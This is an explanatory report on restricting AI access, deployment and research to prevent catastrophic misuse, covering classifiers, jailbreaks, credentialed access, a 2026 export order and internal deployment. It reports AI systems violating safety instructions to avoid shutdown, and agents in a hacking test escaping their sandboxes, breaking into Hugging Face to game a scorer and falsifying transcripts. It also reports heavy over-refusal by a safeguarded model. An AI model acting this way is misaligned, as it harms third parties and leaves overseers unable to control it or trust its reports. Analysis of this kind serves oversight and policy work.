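# Can restricting access, deployment and research prevent catastrophic uses of AI?

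## The case for restricting the use of AI

Restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) can limit who uses a model, stop its developer from releasing it, or prohibit anyone from building it. People who favour them mostly want to prevent catastrophes, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen with a model's help, a hacker using one to take down a power grid, or an AI system that its makers can no longer stop. States already control the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for similar reasons. An AI model is not a physical material, though, and what a restriction can achieve depends a good deal on the form in which people get the model.

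### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are numbers called weights, until the network performs well. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and modify the model.

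A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), so the provider handles every request. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Some providers offer something in between by letting customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further for their own purposes) without giving them the weights. A few developers go further than open weights and also publish their training data and code.

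Whether people can download a model matters most for restricting its use. A host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access or withdraw the model, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all of these controls over any downloaded copy. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for models with private weights. Hosting a model therefore makes restrictions easier to enforce but does not guarantee that they work.

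### Misuse and loss of control

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. Most such abilities also have legitimate uses. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from someone who defends it, and the model's developer often cannot tell which.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it. In the severe scenarios that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers, nobody has a clear way to regain control. Such a scenario requires a system that can undermine human oversight, tends to do so, and operates in a setting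 that gives it the opportunity. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

Misuse and loss of control need different restrictions. Checking customers' identities can keep a terrorist from using a hosted model, but it doesn't stop a system from acting against the wishes of the vetted engineers who run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the two dangers as separate research problems. It recommends testing what happens when someone deliberately retrains an open-weight model for harm and, to address loss of control, developing ways to verify that the AI systems now supervising other AI systems can be trusted.

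### Access, deployment and research

Restrictions can apply at three stages of a model's development and use. Restrictions on access limit who may use a model and for what purposes, for instance by screening customers or blocking certain requests. Restrictions on deployment determine whether outsiders get the model at all, whether it is hosted or downloadable, and whether it goes to everyone at once or to a chosen group first. Restrictions on research apply before the model exists. A government might forbid certain training runs or control the chips they need, and researchers might keep a discovery to themselves. Anderljung and Hazell consider secrecy orders on patents in extreme cases.

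Nearly every such measure also hinders people who mean no harm, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose to judge it by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from use:

(number of misuses × average harm) ÷ (number of uses × average benefit)

The targetedness ratio measures how much more the restriction affects misuse than legitimate use. It depends on how much more likely the restriction is to catch a misuse than to catch a legitimate use by mistake, and on how much it reduces the harm or benefit of whatever it catches. The case for acting is stronger when the product is higher, and if the product is above 1, the restriction removes more harm than benefit.

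The argument for restriction depends heavily on catastrophic harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that one use in a million is malicious. If each misuse does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, the value ratio (total harm from misuse divided by total benefit from ordinary use) is about 0.0001. To break even, a restriction must then prevent a share of misuse ten thousand times larger than the share of ordinary use it prevents. If a misuse could kill a great many people, so that its harm is ten million times an ordinary benefit, the value ratio is about 10, and even a restriction that reduces misuse and ordinary use by the same proportion does more good than harm. Anderljung and Hazell still prefer other remedies where those suffice. They think limits on capability are warranted when the possible harm is high, later measures such as catching the culprit or reducing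 the damage are not enough, and there is a reasonably targeted way to intervene.

### The argument in five steps

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, sets out a line of reasoning that she finds common in some AI safety circles. In paraphrase:

1. AI is becoming steadily more capable, including at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point these abilities could make it much easier for malicious people to carry out hugely harmful attacks, such as hacking critical infrastructure or releasing new bioweapons.
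3. The world contains enough such people, terrorist groups among them, that some will try.
4. Society cannot reliably prevent such attacks at present, and a single one could kill thousands or millions.
5. The only way to manage the risk is therefore strict nonproliferation, which means preventing widespread access to the models in question.

Toner accepts the first four steps and thinks the conclusion is probably wrong. The premises do not all have equally good evidence behind them.

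The claim that AI is becoming more capable is the easiest to accept. According to the UN panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. It is harder to establish that such progress makes mass-casualty attacks much easier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that it does. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with limited expertise, and the paper argues that a similar group with step-by-step guidance from an AI system might do far worse. It adds that some leading systems without bioweapons safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests.

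High test scores do not prove that AI would help someone carry out a real attack, however. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about chemical and biological misuse by non-state groups. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk remains unclear. The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks, since criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations.

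The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, gathers cases of AI misuse. Lone actors have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups have used them in combat and daily operations, and states have used them for offensive hacking. These cases show that some actors are willing to use AI to cause harm, but in none of them did anyone build a mass-casualty weapon with a model's help.

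Hendrycks and colleagues argue that society cannot cope because attackers hold the advantage in the two fields that matter here, biology and cybersecurity. A pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a treatment. Operators of power and water systems may leave known software flaws open for years, because the system cannot go offline or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. An attacker needs only one such flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but that its spread should be limited if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. This rule links Toner's fourth step to her fifth.

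### Compute security, information security and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a nonproliferation strategy to block each way a "rogue actor" (their term for terrorist groups and small pariah states) could obtain a dangerous model.

**Compute security** is meant to stop such an actor from training or running one. Compute is the processing power that a model needs, and under this strategy governments would treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and their recipient, buyers would report every resale or relocation, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against these records. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down in an unauthorised country.

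**Information security** protects the weights of finished models and the research ideas behind them from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They regard protection against the strongest states as implausible, because it could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They worry more about publication than about espionage, and propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

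**Safeguards**, which the paper calls "AI security", apply to models available to the public. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add mechanisms that interrupt it when its internal processing relates to weapons. Identity checks would allow genuine virologists to bypass some of these restrictions. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable when someone used their model to cause great harm.

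The strategy largely leaves research unrestricted. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to development because, they argue, militaries want the same hazardous capabilities that would trigger it. To address rivalry between great powers, they rely on a separate policy of deterrence through threats of sabotage.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner objects to what these three measures target, not to the measures themselves. A policy with a frontier target covers the most capable models at a given time, whatever they can do. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to keep a set level of ability out of reach, however far the frontier has moved.

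Stopping terrorists requires restricting AI at a fixed level of capability, because a model that could walk a novice through making smallpox would remain just as dangerous after better models appeared. But once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly, so the policy has to cover more people and cheaper equipment each year. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Such a regime would become both more invasive and less effective over time.

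Hendrycks and colleagues support compute security, their proposal for controlling AI chips, with a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. That is a good reason to expect the best models to come from the largest clusters. But the argument that chip controls can prevent terrorism depends on dangerous abilities continuing to need large clusters, which the correlation does not show. Toner makes the same distinction, arguing that export controls may limit how many organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands of leading chips but cannot stop someone from stacking eight in a basement.

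Some people reply that the frontier matters most, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, and includes it in her own alternative, which is to use the time before a capability spreads (the "adaptation buffer") to build defences. She also criticises opponents of restriction who stop after showing that nonproliferation would be draconian and ineffective, since that does not reduce the danger. She favours keeping new frontier models private for months or years, but concedes that if AI advances very fast, even a well-used delay may not avert catastrophe.

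She also exempts loss of control from her objection. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would help there. But misuse and loss of control can overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a single person who deliberately releases a capable AI agent without safeguards, with instructions to survive and spread. To rule that out, a government would have to keep a fixed level of capability from everyone inclined to try.

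Part of the disagreement may be over what "nonproliferation" means. Toner reports that many of its advocates, when pressed, worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists and want a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, seem to mean lasting denial.

### Four possible results of a restriction

A restriction can be worth having even if it fails to prevent an attack, so asking only whether restriction works is too coarse. It helps to compare what a particular actor could do with and without the restriction. This comparison has four possible results.

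Restricting AI prevents harm when it stops someone from ever obtaining a dangerous capability, or delays them until defences have made that capability useless. This is most likely to work against people with few resources and no other source of help.

**Restriction delays harm.** Malicious actors obtain the capability later, and the value of the delay depends on how others use the extra time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms early access to a frontier model. The firms removed hidden software flaws before attackers used them, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The firms' head start lasts only until attackers have comparable models.

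**The restriction moves harm elsewhere.** The actor turns to a substitute, another model or route that gives roughly the same capability. FAR.AI's tests found that safeguards vary greatly between companies, and its *AI Security Leaderboard* warns that someone refused by one model could "shop around" for another.

**The restriction does not prevent the harm.** This happens when the actor already has what the attack requires, or when the danger arises somewhere the restriction does not apply. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to Anderljung and Hazell, the program ran on a 2015 MacBook and produced more than 40,000 candidates in a few hours, some predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built it from public data and software. Limits on chatbots would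 not have prevented them from generating the list, though controls on the chemicals needed to make the toxins might still prevent someone from producing them.

One restriction can have several of these results at once, because actors have different alternatives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. State agencies and organised criminal groups may be able to steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model, so withholding a model delays them little. An opportunist with none of those options gains almost all of the model's capability on the day it becomes public.

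## Controlling who may use a hosted model, and for what

A provider that hosts a model can check its customers and their requests at several points. Anderljung and Hazell distinguish user restrictions, which limit who can access a model, from usage restrictions, which limit what anyone can do with it. Commercial providers combine the two because they usually can't tell from a customer's identity or the text of a request alone whether an answer will do harm.

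### How a hosted service checks a request

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes a grey zone of requests that are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. One example is a customer asking a hosted model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would have good reason to ask this.

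A provider can first screen customers when they open an account, by asking who they are and comparing the answer with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists or organisations under US trade restrictions. This is similar to the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks run. Screening can stop a person who is already on a list, and it may deter someone who needs to stay anonymous. It doesn't show what a new customer with a clean record plans to do, and someone can avoid it by using a stolen account.

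The question then reaches the model, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. The model can only guess the customer's purpose from the conversation, so refusal works best against people who state plainly what they want. A more careful person can invent a respectable reason, or split a harmful project into questions that each look ordinary. The antibody question could be one of those, but refusing it would also deny an answer to every honest biologist who asked.

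Many providers also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. They work even when a user has talked the main model into helping. The AI company Anthropic uses them on Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), a request that sets off a cybersecurity classifier goes to a weaker model instead, and the user is notified. Classifiers have to be quick, so they tend to be simple, and Wybitul warns that a capable model may produce answers that a simpler monitor misjudges.

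A jailbreak is a technique for getting round such safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a class of behaviours. It thinks that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, so it tries to make the serious ones hard to find. That should stop an opportunist, though perhaps not a well-funded team.

Monitoring can take in more activity than the other controls. Investigators can compare many requests over several weeks and may recognise a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking parts, but usually only after the model has answered. They also need records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, a policy that it says has real drawbacks with customers.

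Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that when investigators find misuse, they try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts. Banned users still have the model's earlier answers and can try another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that malicious actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation, in which case no single company sees all of it.

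Finally, the provider can switch the model off. This is the only measure that stops an attacker nobody has identified, but it also cuts off every other user. All of these controls depend on the provider keeping the model's weights private.

### How much misuse providers catch

Providers publish counts of the misuse they stop. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, reported in October that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to study. Its latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

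These figures don't measure what share of misuse the companies caught, because nobody knows how much they missed. A rise in bans could mean that detection has improved or that more people are misusing the models.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. The same user also asked it to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations. Those requests helped OpenAI understand how large the operations were, but they also show that the operations were under way even though ChatGPT had not planned them.

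Many of the tasks that such operations give a model are mundane. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose accounts used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but also to extract usernames, format data for worksheets and polish work reports. A classifier that looked at any one of these office tasks alone would be unlikely to block it. Monitoring can catch them because it connects them to the rest of the account's activity.

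The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that all but one of the cases in Anthropic's latest report involved its weaker models. The exception, which involved its strongest models (the Fable and Mythos classes), was a case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. This pattern might mean that the stronger safeguards on Fable 5 work, but Fable 5 came out only in June, near the end of the period the report covers, and criminals may have found the cheaper models good enough.

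Before the launch of Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is the developer's own summary of the tests, but it suggests that an attacker would need considerable skill or luck to unlock the model's full cyber capabilities. It doesn't show how often people get useful help by passing off harmful work as ordinary work.

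### False alarms and the Misuse-Use Tradeoff

A provider could catch more misuse by making its classifiers more sensitive, but this would also block more honest users. Because attackers are rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose that a provider handles 100 million sessions a day, and that one in a million is an attempt at serious misuse. Its classifier flags 99% of those attempts and wrongly flags 1% of all other sessions. The day's results are:

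- 100 attempts at misuse, of which the classifier flags 99 and misses 1
- 99,999,900 legitimate sessions, of which it flags about 1,000,000

Only about one flag in 10,000 marks a real attempt. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate session in a million. Having people check the flags is hardly practical, because at five minutes each, one day's flags would take more than 80,000 hours.

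A provider can't reliably identify attackers by waiting for repeated flags, because false alarms don't occur at random. If they did, an honest account with ten sessions would have about a one in 40 million chance of collecting five or more. But a virologist may set off a biology classifier in nearly every session, and so look much more suspicious than a careful attacker.

Whether such a classifier is worth using depends on how much harm it prevents. Anderljung and Hazell's test multiplies the value ratio (total harm from misuse divided by total benefit from use) by the targetedness ratio. This classifier is 99 times as likely to flag a misuse as a legitimate use, so its targetedness ratio is 99 if blocking a use removes all of its harm or benefit. In the earlier example of modest harm, the value ratio is 0.0001 and the product is about 0.01, so blocking removes about a hundred times as much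 benefit as harm. In the catastrophic example, the value ratio is 10 and the product is 990, so blocking removes 990 times as much harm as benefit. The same million false alarms a day are therefore justified only in the catastrophic case.

Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces how much honest users lose. If that model gives them 90% of the benefit they wanted and gives attackers nothing dangerous, the targetedness ratio rises tenfold. The classifier would still fail the test for modest harms, with a product of about 0.1.

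Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its assessments had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 still would not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

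The classifiers hinder some users more than others, which an average over all users doesn't show. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an early figure from Anthropic that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures.

Honest users who know about a block can at least work around it. Anthropic initially hid a Fable 5 safeguard that limited help with developing frontier language models. It apologised after complaints and made the safeguard visible, but told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

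In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces a response from others. They argue that measures near the start of the chain tend to be blunter. For example, stopping a model from producing any text about violence also stops it from helping a novelist write a violent scene. Punishing someone who incites violence affects far fewer people, but it comes after the harm, so it is a poor safeguard against something as severe as a pandemic.

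### Access tied to credentials

One way to reduce false alarms is to find out more about the person asking. Wybitul argues that safety systems make poor decisions in the grey zone because they infer the context from the request, and an attacker can write the request to suit. A verified employer is much harder to fake. The proposed system would work as follows:

1. The provider defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires.
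2. A classifier decides whether the answer that the model is producing belongs to one of them.
3. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the right credentials, and stops the answer if they do not.

Wybitul suggests starting with a single high-risk category that covers advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. To use the model for these subjects, users would confirm an organisational email address, and someone with authority at the organisation would vouch for them. Everyday requests would need no verification, and the model would refuse clearly harmful requests whatever the user's credentials. It would still answer borderline requests, but the system would keep more detailed logs for later review.

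The classifier in step 2 could be an existing type, but Wybitul also proposes building it into the model. During training, a small module would learn only from examples of advanced virology, and the model would learn to switch it on for such material. Wybitul expects the model to activate the module whenever it needs that knowledge, which would trigger the credential check. The classifier could no longer be less capable than the model it monitors, because it would be part of that model. Researchers have had promising results with this training method in smaller models, but Wybitul's design for large language models is untested.

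Commercial programmes use simpler versions of the idea. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access for cybersecurity. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix for a software flaw works. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, is meant for a smaller group of specialists who have permission to attack a system to test it and who face stronger verification. OpenAI still blocks vetted defenders from using its models to steal credentials or break into other people's systems.

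Biology programmes require more. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must prove its identity and explain its research. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, background checks where appropriate and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours and pay costs from third-party claims if someone violates the terms while using its access. OpenAI may end access without a refund.

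A large drug company can probably meet such terms easily, but they are harder for a small laboratory and nearly impossible for an independent researcher. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work, but OpenAI offers the less restricted service only to select institutions. Anthropic is working with the US government to set up its own programme for life scientists. By August 2026 it had enrolled the first participants but was still limiting other biology and chemistry researchers to its weaker Opus models. Wybitul accepts that credentials will take away some users' privacy and leave others without access.

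Private companies are also deciding which scientists get the best tools. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes instead that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the levels of access and audit developers' claims about their models.

Credentials also establish who someone is, but not what they intend. A malicious employee of a real laboratory would pass, as would anyone who stole a colleague's login. Suppose that four fifths of the million false alarms in the earlier example affect people who can get credentials. Exempting them leaves 200,000 false alarms. If no attacker can get a credential, this is a clear improvement. If half of attackers can, the classifier stops only about half of the attacks. When the harm is catastrophic, that is much worse than having no exemption, because the extra attacks let through matter far more than the false alarms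 avoided. Yet the targetedness ratio still rises, from 99 to about 250. Anderljung and Hazell's product can therefore show that a restriction is better than nothing, but not which of two restrictions is better.

### The export directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed a user restriction that the provider had no way to apply. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

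On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or providing it to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and describes extending export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented. The order took effect immediately. Because Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

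In its statement that evening, Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed. The letter had given no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that such a finding should not be grounds for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

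The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights would probably count as an export. But a customer only sends and receives text, without seeing the weights, and the rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The government might reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that the rules on releases to foreigners exempt compiled software, even though a determined person can reconstruct some of the source code from it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

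The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

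The order probably prevented little misuse. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. These models stayed available throughout. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The case for restricting Mythos 5 was stronger, since Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. But only selected partners had it, and they were using it for defence.

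Nationality was also a poor way to identify attackers. If Anthropic had been able to check it, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. They argue more convincingly that foreign customers lost trust in American providers after seeing a service disappear overnight.

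Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale would rate jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can indeed do the same work.

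## Dangerous use inside the developer, before any release

Customer checks, classifiers and staged releases restrict what outsiders can do with a model. They don't apply to the developer's own use, which usually begins well before release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

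Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internally deployed systems often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Companies give their researchers "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research and the users are employees rather than anonymous customers. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and start training runs. The same model can therefore be more dangerous inside the company than after release.

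### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task with little human direction) software with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for what followed was an internal research model that the company was running with reduced safeguards and never meant to release.

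The agents left messages for one another on a service that their sandboxes shared, and then used it to reach the internet. Some searched other companies' sites for help. They broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, using exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

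METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had impossible tasks, because the flaw in their target could not be exploited. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked,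 while Hugging Face described the intrusion as an attempt to get answers to the test. Both accounts describe an attempt to cheat. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

The damage was limited. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It is more worrying how long OpenAI took to understand what was happening:

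- **12 May:** An agent leaves the first message for other agents during a training run.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** Security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused. They don't know what the message board means, and they wipe it only as a side effect of repairs. Testing resumes.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board.
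- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems.
- **19 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It connects them to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI had better safeguards, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later ran the research model's test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, and found that this could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that the current version of its monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Developers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards during a test, because a model that refuses to hack will seem less capable than it is. But this reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which need not change the model's abilities.

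METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would examine and could redact nonpublic information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators had to use often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The missed warning in May was outside METR's scope, so the evidence for it comes from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to invent a failure of its own.

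### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but that it had made only 27 of these incidents public.

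The suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, neither of which was written for AI. It asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, so even a thousand proven violations would cost each of them only $2.5 million. The state also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter much more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

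### Loss of control, insiders and automated research

The break-in was a case of loss of control, since the agents acted against the wishes of the people running them. A developer's own staff are also a risk. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could direct an internal system towards harmful goals, deliberately or through badly written instructions. Identity checks would not stop a malicious employee, who has already passed them, and a helpful-only model would not refuse. A monitor designed to detect disobedience might also miss the misuse, because the model would be following instructions. The company would have to limit what each employee can do with a model, and monitor the employees as well as the model.

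Companies also use AI to build stronger AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This can be dangerous even if nobody disobeys or means harm. If models speed up research, a company could develop dangerous capabilities before it has safeguards for them, and before anyone outside knows. Limits on release do not slow this process, because the company can use the models for research without releasing them.

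It is also hard for outsiders to check. When METR examined Anthropic's assessment of this risk, it relied partly on evidence the public cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages redacted from the public version of Anthropic's report.

### How withholding a model moves risk inward

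A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to release gives up the income from selling it but can still use it internally, where outsiders can't examine it. Kwon and Casper note that regulators learn about public models from users' complaints, independent researchers, journalists and competitors, whether or not the developer cooperates. With an internal model, regulators depend almost entirely on what the company tells them.

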